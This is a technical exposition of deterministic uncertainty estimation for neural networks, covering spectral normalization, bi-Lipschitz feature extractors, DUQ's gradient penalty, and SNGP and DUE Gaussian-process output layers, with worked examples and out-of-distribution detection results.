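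Batch normalization divides each channel by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned factor. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a factor of 1, the layer stretches it tenfold, even when the weights of neighbouring layers are constrained. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 method also constrains batch normalization, reducing the learned factor whenever the layer's Lipschitz constant is too large.

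Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that power iteration is exact for dense layers and for convolutions with filters one pixel wide. For larger filters, a common approximation reshapes the filter weights into a matrix and computes its norm, which differs from the norm of the convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 filter of ones has a reshaped norm of 3, but it multiplies the values in a region of constant brightness by 9. Limiting the reshaped norm to 0.9 would still allow the convolution to stretch its input by a factor of 2.7. According to Postels and colleagues, exact methods for convolutions take too much computation to be practical. Liu and colleagues suspect that convolutional layers need a larger limit c than dense ones because of this imprecision and the rescaling by batch normalization and dropout.

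Each output of a transformer's attention layer is an average of the input vectors, weighted by how strongly each one matches the vector at that output's position. Standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if every weight matrix has norm 1. For example, suppose the sequence is two numbers, x_1 = 0 and x_2 = t, and every weight matrix equals 1. The first output weights x_1 and x_2 in proportion to exp(x_1·x_1) and exp(x_1·x_2), so it equals t/2. A small change in x_1 changes this output by 1/2 + t²/4 times as much. This factor is 25.5 at t = 10 and about 2,500 at t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases.

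Transformers use layer normalization, which rescales each vector, to keep the vectors from growing too large. BERT applies it after adding the shortcut, and because layer normalization gives the same output for a vector and its double, the lower bound on distances between outputs fails. Limiting the spectral norms of the weight matrices is therefore not enough to make a standard transformer bi-Lipschitz.

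### What a convolutional residual network preserves

Smith and colleagues offer a weaker explanation that does allow for downsampling. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies carrying broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carrying fine texture and sharp edges. Downsampling by a factor of two is equivalent to an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second pixel. Dropping pixels preserves slow changes in brightness across the image but makes high frequencies indistinguishable from low ones. For example, the pixel rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1.

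Smith and colleagues then examine whether each operation in the residual blocks preserves the low-frequency part until the network downsamples it. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor and cannot move content from one frequency to another. Batch normalization rescales all frequencies in a channel equally, apart from a shift in average brightness. ReLU, however, spreads content across frequencies, because it sets some pixels to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

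Spreading cannot increase the low-frequency distance between two images if their difference is already concentrated there, meaning that the low band holds more of it than any other band of the same width. Under this condition, and with α below 1, g shrinks low-frequency distances. The triangle inequality then gives a lower constant of 1 − α for the low-frequency part of h(x). (An appendix to the paper prints the lower constant of an ordinary residual block as 1/(1 + α). This is too high, as g(x) = −0.9x shows, and the paper's own proof uses 1 − α.)

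A network that halves the resolution twice can preserve the lowest quarter of the frequency range in each direction. For a CIFAR image, this corresponds to an 8 × 8 grid. The argument applies only up to the last feature map, after which many classifiers reduce each channel to its mean over the whole grid.

The condition must hold for the difference between the two images and for the difference between their feature maps at every layer. Smith and colleagues could not prove that it does, so they tested it on Wide ResNets. On FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, 86% of the inputs met the condition, but only 18% to 25% did after the first block. The conclusion, that g reduces the low-frequency distance, held far more often. The table gives the share of tested cases in which it held, for the block with the lowest share.

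| Limit c | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| 9 | 61% | 85% | 100% |
| No limit | 60% | 86% | 100% |

The networks with c above 1 often broke the rule early in training but later satisfied it, and Smith and colleagues have no explanation for this. The results support their account of why these networks keep coarse differences between ordinary images, but give little reason to credit spectral normalization, at least on CIFAR-10, where networks without any limit did just as well. A limit below 1 did guarantee the property in every test, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 94.5% with c = 0.9, compared with 95.5% with no limit and 95.8% with c = 3.

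Distance preservation also fails for images chosen to break it. Smith and colleagues searched for such images by starting from an image and taking many small random steps, removing from each step the component that would change the distance between the new features and the original ones. On CIFAR-10, the search moved images a distance of 4.47 while their features moved only 0.89 with c = 0.9 and 0.71 with c = 6, so the stricter limit helped a little. Low-frequency changes were no harder to hide than others, although the theorem predicts they would be if its condition held at every layer. When the researchers forced the condition to hold by adding a low-pass filter after every block, the search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly unchanged, but accuracy fell greatly.

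### Tighter bounds by construction

Bounding each layer separately gives a loose bound on the whole network. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has a spectral norm of 2. Multiplying the norms gives a bound of 4, although the two layers together leave the input unchanged. Errors in the layers' Lipschitz constants can loosen the bound further. Luo and colleagues correct several published constants, including that of the sigmoid activation function, which is 1/4 but was given as 1 in earlier work. In a stack of ten sigmoid layers, the wrong value would inflate the bound about a millionfold.

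Kinoshita and Toyoizumi measured how loose the bound is by fitting y = 50x with networks whose Lipschitz constant was limited to a chosen L. With a tight bound, L = 50 would be enough. Networks with spectral normalization needed an L of about 100, so their actual Lipschitz constant was only about half the limit.

One remedy is to use layers that preserve distances exactly. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to build orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths. The product rule is then tight, because every factor is 1. But if the output has fewer dimensions than the input, the matrix must send some directions to zero, consistent with the theorem of Smith and colleagues.

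Kinoshita and Toyoizumi instead control the whole function with two numbers, α and β. Their network learns a convex function G, one that curves upwards everywhere, and adds a quadratic term to it:

F(y) = G(y) + ‖y‖²/(2β)

For an input x, the output is

f(x) = argmax over y of {y·x − F(y)} + αx

The quadratic term makes F curve upwards at a rate of at least 1/β, so the maximising y moves at most β times as far as x does, and it never moves against x because F is convex. Adding αx therefore guarantees that f multiplies every distance by a factor between α and α + β. With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, f can at most halve or double a distance. If G is zero, the maximum is at y = βx and the output is 2x. If G is very steep around one point, y hardly moves and the output is close to 0.5x plus a constant. In the test with y = 50x, this network succeeded at L = 50.

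To control the bounds exactly, the network must solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. It does this by gradient descent, and stopping early makes the bounds approximate. Training can avoid differentiating through all the descent steps, but only with a formula that involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. A single network of this kind can represent only gradients of convex functions, so it cannot represent y = −x either. Its input and output also have the same dimension, so it cannot by itself reduce an image to a few hundred features. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi also used the construction in place of DUQ's gradient penalty for uncertainty estimation, and report that it can improve on earlier methods.

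## DUQ: class centroids and a gradient penalty

Van Amersfoort and colleagues published Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) in 2020. It replaces the softmax output layer with distances to class centres, reviving the radial basis function network, a design from the 1990s that researchers had abandoned because it was hard to train. To discourage feature collapse, DUQ adds a term to the training loss instead of rescaling the weight matrices.

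### Distances to the centroids

For each class c, the output layer holds a weight matrix W_c and a centroid e_c, a vector of n numbers that marks the centre of the class. It multiplies the features h(x) by W_c and compares the result with e_c:

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

The kernel value K_c is 1 when the projected features coincide with the centroid and falls towards 0 as they move away, at a rate set by the length scale σ. DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value, and its uncertainty is the distance to the nearest centroid. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh write this uncertainty as a score, 1 − max K_c(x), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024).

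Suppose there are two classes, with n = 2 and σ = 0.1, and an input has the features (1, 0.5). Let W_1 have the rows (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.2), and let W_2 have the rows (0, 0.4) and (0.2, 1).

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected features | (1.1, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7) |
| Centroid | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Squared distance | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Kernel value | 0.61 | 0.04 |

The prediction is class 1, with an uncertainty of 0.39. If the squared distance were 1 for both classes, both kernel values would be nearly zero and the uncertainty would be almost 1. Softmax probabilities cannot both be near zero, because they must sum to one. Kernel values don't have to sum to one, so DUQ can indicate that an input fits none of the classes.

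The separate matrices let each class ignore different features. For example, the matrix for ships can discard colour while the matrix for birds keeps it, so training puts less pressure on the feature extractor to drop colour. Having a matrix for each class also makes the output layer much larger. On CIFAR-10, with 512 features and centroids of length 512, the ten matrices contain about 2.6 million weights, compared with 5,120 in an ordinary output layer.

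### The loss and the moving centroids

DUQ treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With y_c = 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss for one input is

−Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

The first term pulls the projected features towards the correct centroid, and the second pushes them away from the others. In the example, the loss is 0.54 if class 1 is correct and 4.18 if class 2 is. The logarithm also helps with one of the old training problems. Far from a centroid, the kernel is almost flat, so its own gradient provides little training signal. But −log K_c is the squared distance divided by 2nσ², so its gradient grows with distance.

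The other old problem was that the centroids were unstable. DUQ does not learn them by gradient descent. After each batch of training images, it updates a running count N_c and a running sum m_c for each class:

N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ) · (number of images of class c in the batch)

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) · (sum of W_c h(x) over those images)

The new centroid is m_c/N_c. For images, van Amersfoort and colleagues set γ = 0.999, so if a class appears about equally often in every batch, each batch moves its centroid a thousandth of the way towards the class's average in that batch. With the network's weights fixed, the average is the best position for the correct-class term of the loss, which is a sum of squared distances. The paper describes it as minimising the whole loss, but this overlooks the term that repels images of other classes. That repulsion would make the centroids keep drifting outwards,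 but an ordinary penalty on large network weights prevents this.

### The gradient penalty

The loss specifies where training images should go but not what happens to other inputs. DUQ therefore adds a penalty based on how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input:

λ · (‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

Each entry of the gradient ∇_x is the rate at which the sum of the kernel values changes with one input number. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version is two-sided because it penalizes gradients longer or shorter than 1. The one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇_x Σ_c K_c‖² − 1), penalizes only longer ones. The table gives both for λ = 1.

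| Length of the gradient | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

A constant function has zero gradient everywhere. The two-sided penalty discourages this, while the one-sided penalty and an upper Lipschitz bound both allow it.

The two-sided penalty also conflicts somewhat with the classification loss. That loss is lowest when an image maps exactly to its class centroid and far from all the others, but every kernel is flat at that point, so the gradient is zero. To reduce the penalty, the network has to keep training images slightly away from the centroid. The resulting increase in classification loss can be small, since a kernel value of 0.95 for the correct class adds only about 0.05.

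### Why collapse remains possible

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their argument for the two-sided penalty speculative. A gradient describes the change along one direction, so the penalty doesn't constrain sensitivity in the directions orthogonal to it. For a CIFAR-10 image, there are 3,071 such independent directions. In the toy problem with a relevant input x_1 and an irrelevant input x_2, suppose that the sum of the kernel values changes at a rate of 1 with x_1 and not at all with x_2. The gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1, so the penalty is zero even though the output is the same for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000). Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that collapse still seems mathematically possible, and say that explaining why the penalty helps needs more work.

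The sum of the kernel values can also stay constant when the features move. Halfway between two centroids, a small step can raise one kernel value as much as it lowers the other.

Penalising the gradient of the feature vector itself would be more direct, and van Amersfoort and colleagues tried it. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation because each entry of the vector has its own gradient, so they used an estimate from random projections. The estimate worked on two moons but was too noisy on larger datasets. An invertible feature extractor, which cannot collapse, also did well on two moons, but they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from it on larger images.

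The penalty is also only a soft constraint. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi point out that the trained network may not be bi-Lipschitz, and that the method gives no bounds on the bi-Lipschitz constants. Barbu and Mou question whether the gradient should stay away from zero. Their compact support network has zero gradient far from the training data, and they report better OOD detection and lower test error than DUQ.

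### Two moons and clothing images

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 20 units on 1,000 points from the two moons dataset. With the two-sided penalty, its uncertainty was low on the crescents and high elsewhere, including in the gap between them. Without a penalty, its uncertainty was low even far from the data, and the one-sided penalty did not improve this. This is good evidence that the lower side of the penalty matters in two dimensions, where the gradient leaves only one direction unconstrained.

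The next test used a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST's clothing images, with MNIST's handwritten digits as OOD inputs. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for the same network with a softmax output and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. A method based on generative models reached 0.994 but needed much more compute to train.

The penalty contributed little to this result. The table gives averages over five runs for different penalty weights. NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, was a second OOD set for choosing λ.

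| λ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST | AUROC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.2 | 92.2% | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| 0.3 | 92.3% | 0.944 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

Replacing softmax with kernel distances raised the AUROC from 0.843 to 0.948 without the gradient penalty. The best penalty weight added 0.007, no more than the variation between runs. Weights of 0.2 or more made detection of MNIST worse than using no penalty.

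Kinoshita and Toyoizumi repeated the experiment with their provably bi-Lipschitz network in place of the penalty. The AUROC rose from 0.862 to 0.896 against MNIST and from 0.900 to 0.964 against NotMNIST, and accuracy rose by one point. Their version of DUQ was much weaker than the original, at 88.9% accuracy, so the comparison does not show that the replacement would beat a well-tuned DUQ. They also set the guaranteed lower constant α to zero in this test, so a guaranteed limit on how far the network shrinks distances cannot explain the gain.

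### Photographs and house numbers

The penalty mattered much more on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as the OOD inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used a ResNet-18 and obtained these AUROCs:

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUQ without the penalty | 0.861 ± 0.032 |
| Plain softmax network | 0.906 ± 0.007 |
| DUQ with λ = 0.5 | 0.927 ± 0.013 |
| Ensemble of five softmax networks | 0.933 ± 0.008 |

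Without the penalty, DUQ did worse than softmax, the reverse of the result on clothing. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that images within each CIFAR-10 class vary so much that the loss encourages the network to map very different images to one centroid. With the penalty, DUQ came close to the ensemble. Most CIFAR-10 test images then had kernel values near 1, while the values for house numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so many house numbers still landed fairly near a centroid.

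The penalty lowered accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 94.2% to 93.2%. The plain softmax network reached 94.1%, and an ensemble reached 95.2%.

To test detection and accuracy together, van Amersfoort and colleagues mixed the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets, discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, counting every SVHN image as an error. DUQ and the ensemble performed very similarly. In the same test with FashionMNIST and MNIST, DUQ did better, although the ensemble was 1.2 points more accurate on FashionMNIST alone.

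A recent rerun gave less favourable results. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 three times with a ResNet-18 and the same penalty weight of 0.5. They tested it on five OOD datasets, grouped by whether they resemble the training images (near-OOD) or not (far-OOD).

| Model | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| Plain softmax network | 0.872 | 0.912 |
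| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 |

The far-OOD gap between DUQ and softmax is within the variation between runs, but the near-OOD gap is larger. The rerun used the original paper's settings but trained for 200 epochs instead of 75 without retuning λ, and retuning it might have closed the gap. Even so, DUQ's advantage over plain softmax on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to the longer training schedule and wider set of OOD images.

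### Choosing the penalty weight without OOD data

λ is hard to choose. Validation accuracy cannot guide the choice because it tends to fall as the penalty gets stronger, and choosing λ on the OOD test set would give the method an unfair advantage. For FashionMNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose λ on NotMNIST instead. They note that the best λ for NotMNIST was also the best for MNIST, but in the table above λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5 tie on NotMNIST, and 0.5 would have been a poor choice for MNIST.

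For CIFAR-10 they used no OOD data. They chose the λ that gave the highest AUROC when the uncertainty score was used to separate correctly classified validation images from misclassified ones. This procedure suits applications such as medical scans, where nobody has examples of a disease that has not yet appeared. It assumes that a score good at finding mistakes on familiar images will also be good at finding unfamiliar images, which they found to be true for this pair of datasets.

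The length scale σ raises a similar problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose it by validation accuracy with λ = 0, which gave 0.1 on both image datasets. They acknowledge that this may not give the best OOD detection. On two moons, σ hardly affected accuracy but did affect the uncertainty, and only a small σ gave good results. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise a kernel value from 0.5 to 0.84 with the features unchanged.

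Postels and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST with a range of penalty weights λ, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. The uncertainty score became worse at ranking correct predictions ahead of wrong ones as λ increased, with a correlation of −0.83. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves described training as sensitive to λ and replaced the penalty with spectral normalization, which is also faster. Others had trouble training DUQ on larger tasks, which *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) attributes to the penalty.

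### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

DUQ uses a single score for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For example, suppose a handwritten digit is equally likely to be labeled 3 or 8. The expected loss for class 3 is −½ log K_3 − ½ log(1 − K_3), which is lowest at K_3 = 0.5, and the same holds for class 8. A perfectly trained network therefore gives this digit a kernel value of 0.5 for each of the two classes and an uncertainty of 0.5.

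An image of a coat could have projected features at the same distance from the centroid for 3 and far from every other centroid. Its kernel value for class 3 would also be 0.5 and the rest would be close to zero, so its uncertainty would be 0.5. The two images differ in their second-largest kernel value, but the score uses only the largest.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that DUQ learns aleatoric uncertainty. On two overlapping Gaussian clusters, its uncertainty was higher where the classes overlap. They had no formal way to separate this from epistemic uncertainty and left the problem to future work. DDU later separated the two by computing a different score for each.

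The distinction matters when the score is used to choose which images to label. A label for the coat would add information about a kind of image missing from the training data, while another label for the ambiguous digit would add little.

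## SNGP and DUE: Gaussian process output layers

DUQ measures how far an input lies from one centroid per class. SNGP, short for Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process, measures distance from the training examples, using an approximate Gaussian process on spectrally normalized features. DUE, developed at Oxford in 2021, also puts a Gaussian process on spectrally normalized features but approximates it differently. Both methods also suit regression, where the target is a number and DUQ's binary cross-entropy loss does not apply.

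### A Gaussian process on the features

A Gaussian process treats the logit at every input as uncertain. Before seeing any labels, SNGP assumes that each logit has mean 0 and variance σ², and that the logits of two inputs with features h and h′ have the covariance

σ² · exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2)

Inputs with nearby features therefore get similar logits, and inputs with distant features get nearly independent ones. The parameter σ² is the kernel amplitude. Training labels move the logits away from 0 and reduce their variance only near the training features.

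Exact Gaussian process inference inverts a matrix with one row per training example, so the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 10¹⁴ operations. In classification, the posterior over the logits also has no closed form. Liu and colleagues address both problems with established approximations.

**Random cosine features.** SNGP computes D numbers from the feature vector h(x):

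Φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(W h(x) + b)

The entries of W come from a standard normal distribution and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. SNGP draws both once and never trains them. On average, the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(x′) equals the covariance above. To see why, take σ = 1 and a single random row w:

2 cos(w·h + b) cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b)

The last term averages to zero over b, and the average of cos(w·(h − h′)) over w is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). The Gaussian process then becomes a linear model with logit Φ(x)·β, where β is a vector of D trainable weights with a standard normal prior. The computation it requires depends on D, usually 1,024, instead of the number of training examples.

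**The Laplace approximation.** Training finds the best single value of β. The Laplace approximation describes the remaining uncertainty about β as a Gaussian centred on that value, with a spread that depends on how sharply the loss curves around it. With two classes, the inverse of its covariance matrix, called the precision matrix, is

P = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Φ(x_i)Φ(x_i)ᵀ

where p_i is the predicted probability for training example i. Each example adds precision in the direction of its own cosine features, so β becomes more certain in the directions that the training data cover. (The 2022 paper replaces I with τI and calls τ the prior variance, although in this formula it acts as the inverse of the variance. The two agree at τ = 1.)

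### The two algorithms

Training differs little from that of an ordinary classifier:

1. Draw W and b at random and freeze them.
2. For each batch, update β and the feature extractor by gradient descent on the classification loss, then apply spectral normalization.
3. During the last epoch, start from P = I and add p_i(1 − p_i)Φ(x_i)Φ(x_i)ᵀ for every training example.
4. Invert P once.

Prediction takes a single pass through the network:

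1. Compute h(x) and then Φ(x).
2. Compute the mean logit m = Φ(x)·β.
3. Compute the variance v = Φ(x)ᵀP⁻¹Φ(x).
4. Compute the class probabilities as softmax(m / √(1 + (π/8)·v)).

The last step, the mean-field approximation, estimates the correct probability, which is the average of the softmax over the Gaussian distribution of the logits. The constant π/8 comes from replacing the sigmoid curve with a cumulative Gaussian, for which that average has a simple formula. The 2020 version instead averaged the softmax outputs of ten random samples of the logits. Both approaches run the feature extractor only once, and Liu and colleagues found that they perform similarly.

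Strictly, the features should stay fixed while P accumulates, but Liu and colleagues kept training them in the last epoch and saw no significant effect. With several classes, each has its own P because p_i differs by class. At D = 1,024, each matrix has about a million entries, so a thousand classes would need about a billion. TensorFlow's official tutorial, *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP*, therefore uses a single matrix for all classes. The mean-field step then divides all of an input's logits by the same number, so it can lower the confidence but not change the predicted class.

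The 2020 experiments used a moving average of P over training batches. Liu and colleagues say this average converges to the value for the whole training set, but their formula converges to the sum for one typical batch, which is far smaller. The scale of the variance therefore depends on the batch size. Accumulating P exactly in the last epoch avoids this.

### How much the variance lowers confidence

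Suppose a Gaussian process with σ² = 1 has one training point, where the logit is observed without noise. At distance d from that point in feature space, the variance is 1 − exp(−d²). If the observed logit is 4, the mean logit at distance d is 4·exp(−d²/2). The table gives the two-class confidence when the mean stays at 4 and only the variance changes, and when both change.

| Distance d | Variance | Confidence, mean fixed at 4 | Confidence, mean returning to 0 |
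|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.979 | 0.967 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.973 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.967 | 0.509 |

A variance of 1 divides a logit of 4 by only 1.18, which lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.967. Nearly all of the fall in the last column comes from the mean. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 through variance alone would require a variance of about 245. Far from the data, confidence therefore falls substantially only if the mean logit returns to zero or the kernel amplitude is large.

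The example also overstates how much the variance falls near the training point, because a class label gives less information than a known logit. In the formula for P, a training example classified with a confidence of 0.982 has a weight of 0.018. One such training example lowers the variance at its own location from 1 to 0.98, a hundred at the same location lower it to 0.36, and a thousand lower it to 0.05. Confidently classified examples have the smallest weights, so SNGP needs many of them before its variance distinguishes familiar regions from empty ones.

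Liu and colleagues choose σ by minimising the log loss on a small validation set of in-distribution images, but these images give little information about how large the variance should be far from the training data. They compare the effect of σ to temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. They also report that σ hardly affects OOD detection, probably because multiplying every uncertainty by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. This holds for the variance, but the softmax confidence can rank inputs differently when σ changes. For example, an input with logit 4 and variance 1 has higher confidence than one with logit 3 and variance 0, but if σ² is ten times as large, the first input's adjusted logit falls to 1.8 and the order reverses.

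A different score relies on the logits directly. The 2020 paper detected OOD inputs with the Dempster–Shafer score, which for K classes with logits m_k is

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(m_k))

With two classes, logits of (4, 4) and (0, 0) both give softmax probabilities of one half, but their scores are 0.02 and 0.5. The score can therefore distinguish an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither, which DUQ's score could not always do. With CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as the OOD source, this score raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.984 in the 2022 paper. The score has no separate variance term, so this result is consistent with the example above, in which the mean's return to zero accounts for most of the effect.

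SNGP's variance also covers only the output weights β, because the method treats the feature extractor's weights as certain. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg ranked SNGP among the strongest single-model methods but noted that it misses the uncertainty between solutions that separate training runs would find. Ensembles capture this uncertainty, and Liu and colleagues recommend ensembling several SNGP models where resources permit.

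### Random cosine features far from the data

Far from the training data, an exact Gaussian process's prediction returns to its prior because every kernel value approaches zero. The random features are cosines, which don't decay with distance, so they can approximate this behavior only if their contributions cancel. Far from the data, the angles W h(x) + b are effectively random. With σ = 1, the logit Φ(x)·β is a sum of D terms with random signs, and its standard deviation is ‖β‖/√D, or ‖β‖/32 for 1,024 features.

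Whether this is small depends on the length of β. Since Φ(x) has a length of about 1, β must have a length of at least 4 to produce a logit of 4. At length 4, distant logits have a standard deviation of 0.125 and the confidence stays close to 0.5. If a complicated decision boundary requires a β of length 100, distant logits have a standard deviation of 3.1, and a logit of 3.1 gives a confidence of 0.96. The 2020 experiments did not penalize the length of β.

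Liu and colleagues compared the random-feature approximation with an exact Gaussian process on a one-dimensional regression problem with two separate clusters of training points. Outside the clusters, the exact process's mean returned to zero and its variance rose. The approximation behaved much the same, with some periodic ripples.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found a more serious problem on a similar toy dataset. With 1,000 training points, SNGP's uncertainty was wide in the gap between clusters, but with 1 million points from the same distribution, it was as narrow there as on the training data. This happens because a linear model with D weights has only D directions to learn, and the training examples usually have at least a small component in most of them. If the square of this component averages 0.0001, the variance in that direction is 1/(1 + 0.0001·N) for N regression examples with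 unit noise, which is 0.91 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for 1 million. In an exact Gaussian process, the variance in a sufficiently distant region stays near σ² however many examples there are elsewhere.

The scale of the features matters too. If the entries of W have standard deviation s, the kernel value for two feature vectors a distance d apart is exp(−s²d²/2). At d = 10, this is practically zero for s = 1 and 0.88 for s = 0.05. Liu and colleagues found SNGP fairly insensitive to this scale, but in 2026 Hofman and colleagues set s to 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet, which suggests that no single value suits every feature extractor.

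The 2020 implementation can also hide distance because it applies layer normalization to the features before computing the cosines. This discards the features' overall length. If an input's features point in the same direction as a training example's but lie much farther out, the output layer cannot distinguish the two, even if spectral normalization preserved the distance between them.

### Two ovals and two moons

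Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on two 2D classification problems, two moons and two ovals. Each has 500 training points per class and a cluster of OOD points. A straight line can separate the long, flat Gaussian clusters of two ovals, but not the crescents of two moons.

The neural networks had 12 residual layers of 128 units. The reference was an exact Gaussian process with the two coordinates as input. All the models reached nearly 100% accuracy, so the researchers compared them by mapping their uncertainty across the plane.

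- The exact Gaussian process was certain near the training points and uncertain everywhere else, including at the OOD cluster.
- An ensemble of ten ordinary networks was uncertain only near the decision boundary, and classified the OOD points confidently.
- The network with a Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization still followed the decision boundary to a large extent.
- SNGP's uncertainty map closely resembled the exact one.

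The last two models differ only in spectral normalization, and the gap between them agrees with the earlier four-network comparison on two moons. The networks first map the two coordinates to 128 numbers and never reduce the dimension after that, so the proof for residual blocks nearly applies here, unlike in an image network.

How good SNGP looks also depends on which uncertainty score is plotted. The main figure of the 2020 paper showed the variance of the logit for the Gaussian process models but a score based on class probability for the ensemble. In the supplement, Liu and colleagues plotted the probability-based score for every model, and the decision boundary influenced all the Gaussian process maps more strongly. They suggest that the variance may be the better uncertainty score, but their later image tests rely mainly on softmax confidence.

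### DUE and deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process kernel to the features of a neural network and trains both together. Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, is a version of this older idea with a constrained feature extractor. It replaces SNGP's random cosines with inducing points, a small set of m artificial examples that stand in for the training set. Their positions in feature space, and the distribution of the logits there, are trainable. For an input x, the variance of a logit is

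v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k + kᵀK⁻¹SK⁻¹k

where k holds the kernel values between the features of x and the inducing points, K holds those between the inducing points, and S is the covariance of the logits at the inducing points. Far from all of them, k approaches zero and v(x) returns to its starting value k(x, x), whether the model has seen a thousand examples or a million. This fixes the shrinking variance of random features. The mean returns to a constant that DUE learns for each class, and nothing forces these constants to be equal, so the class probabilities far away need not be exactly uniform.

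DUE trains on a lower bound of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the training labels after averaging over all its possible functions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show that this objective rewards feature collapse. For regression with N examples, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−½ log|σ²K + s²I| − ½ yᵀ(σ²K + s²I)⁻¹y

where K now holds the kernel values between all the training examples, y holds the targets and s² is the noise variance. The second term measures the fit to the data and always equals −N/2 when the scales σ² and s² are optimal. Any further gain must come from making the determinant in the first term smaller, and the network can do this by moving features together.

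With two training examples, σ² = 1 and s² = 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k², where k is the kernel value between them. The first term contributes −0.01 if their features are 3 apart (k ≈ 0.01) and +1.95 if their features coincide (k = 1). The gain from making the features coincide grows without limit as the noise variance s² approaches zero.

The proof is for regression and covers only how the training points move. The paper shows by experiment that OOD inputs end up among them, a likely side effect of the network squeezing its input space. Earlier versions of deep kernel learning made the problem worse in other ways. One reduced the features to 25 dimensions before the Gaussian process, and two had to be trained first with an ordinary output layer.

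DUE removes both steps and uses residual connections and spectral normalization. It places the initial inducing points by clustering the features of 1,000 random training images, and sets the kernel's initial length scale to the average distance between those features. On two moons, four inducing points were enough for confidence to drop in regions away from the crescents, whereas an unconstrained network with the same kind of output layer remained confident there.

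### DUE on photographs and medical decisions

For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a Wide ResNet with a spectral norm limit of 3 and ten inducing points. Using 1,000 inducing points did not significantly change accuracy or log loss, presumably because the features form one tight cluster per class. The table gives the accuracy and the AUROC against SVHN, averaged over five runs. SV-DKL is an earlier deep kernel method, trained here with DUE's constraints.

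| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax network | 96.2% | 0.932 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 |
| SV-DKL with constraints | 95.7% | 0.959 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 |

DUE came close to the ensemble and beat SNGP, which the researchers attribute to its better approximation of the Gaussian process. That conclusion is less certain than the table suggests, because in the 2022 experiments by Liu and colleagues on the same pair of datasets, SNGP roughly matched DUE's AUROC with the softmax confidence and exceeded it with the Dempster–Shafer score. Differences in implementation and score therefore change AUROC by at least as much as the gap between the two output layers.

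A second experiment tested regression by predicting how much a treatment would help each person in a dataset of about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. DUE predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment, and uses the variance of the difference as its uncertainty. This requires modeling the two outcomes jointly, because the variance of the difference depends on their covariance. If each outcome has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, the difference has a variance of only 0.2.

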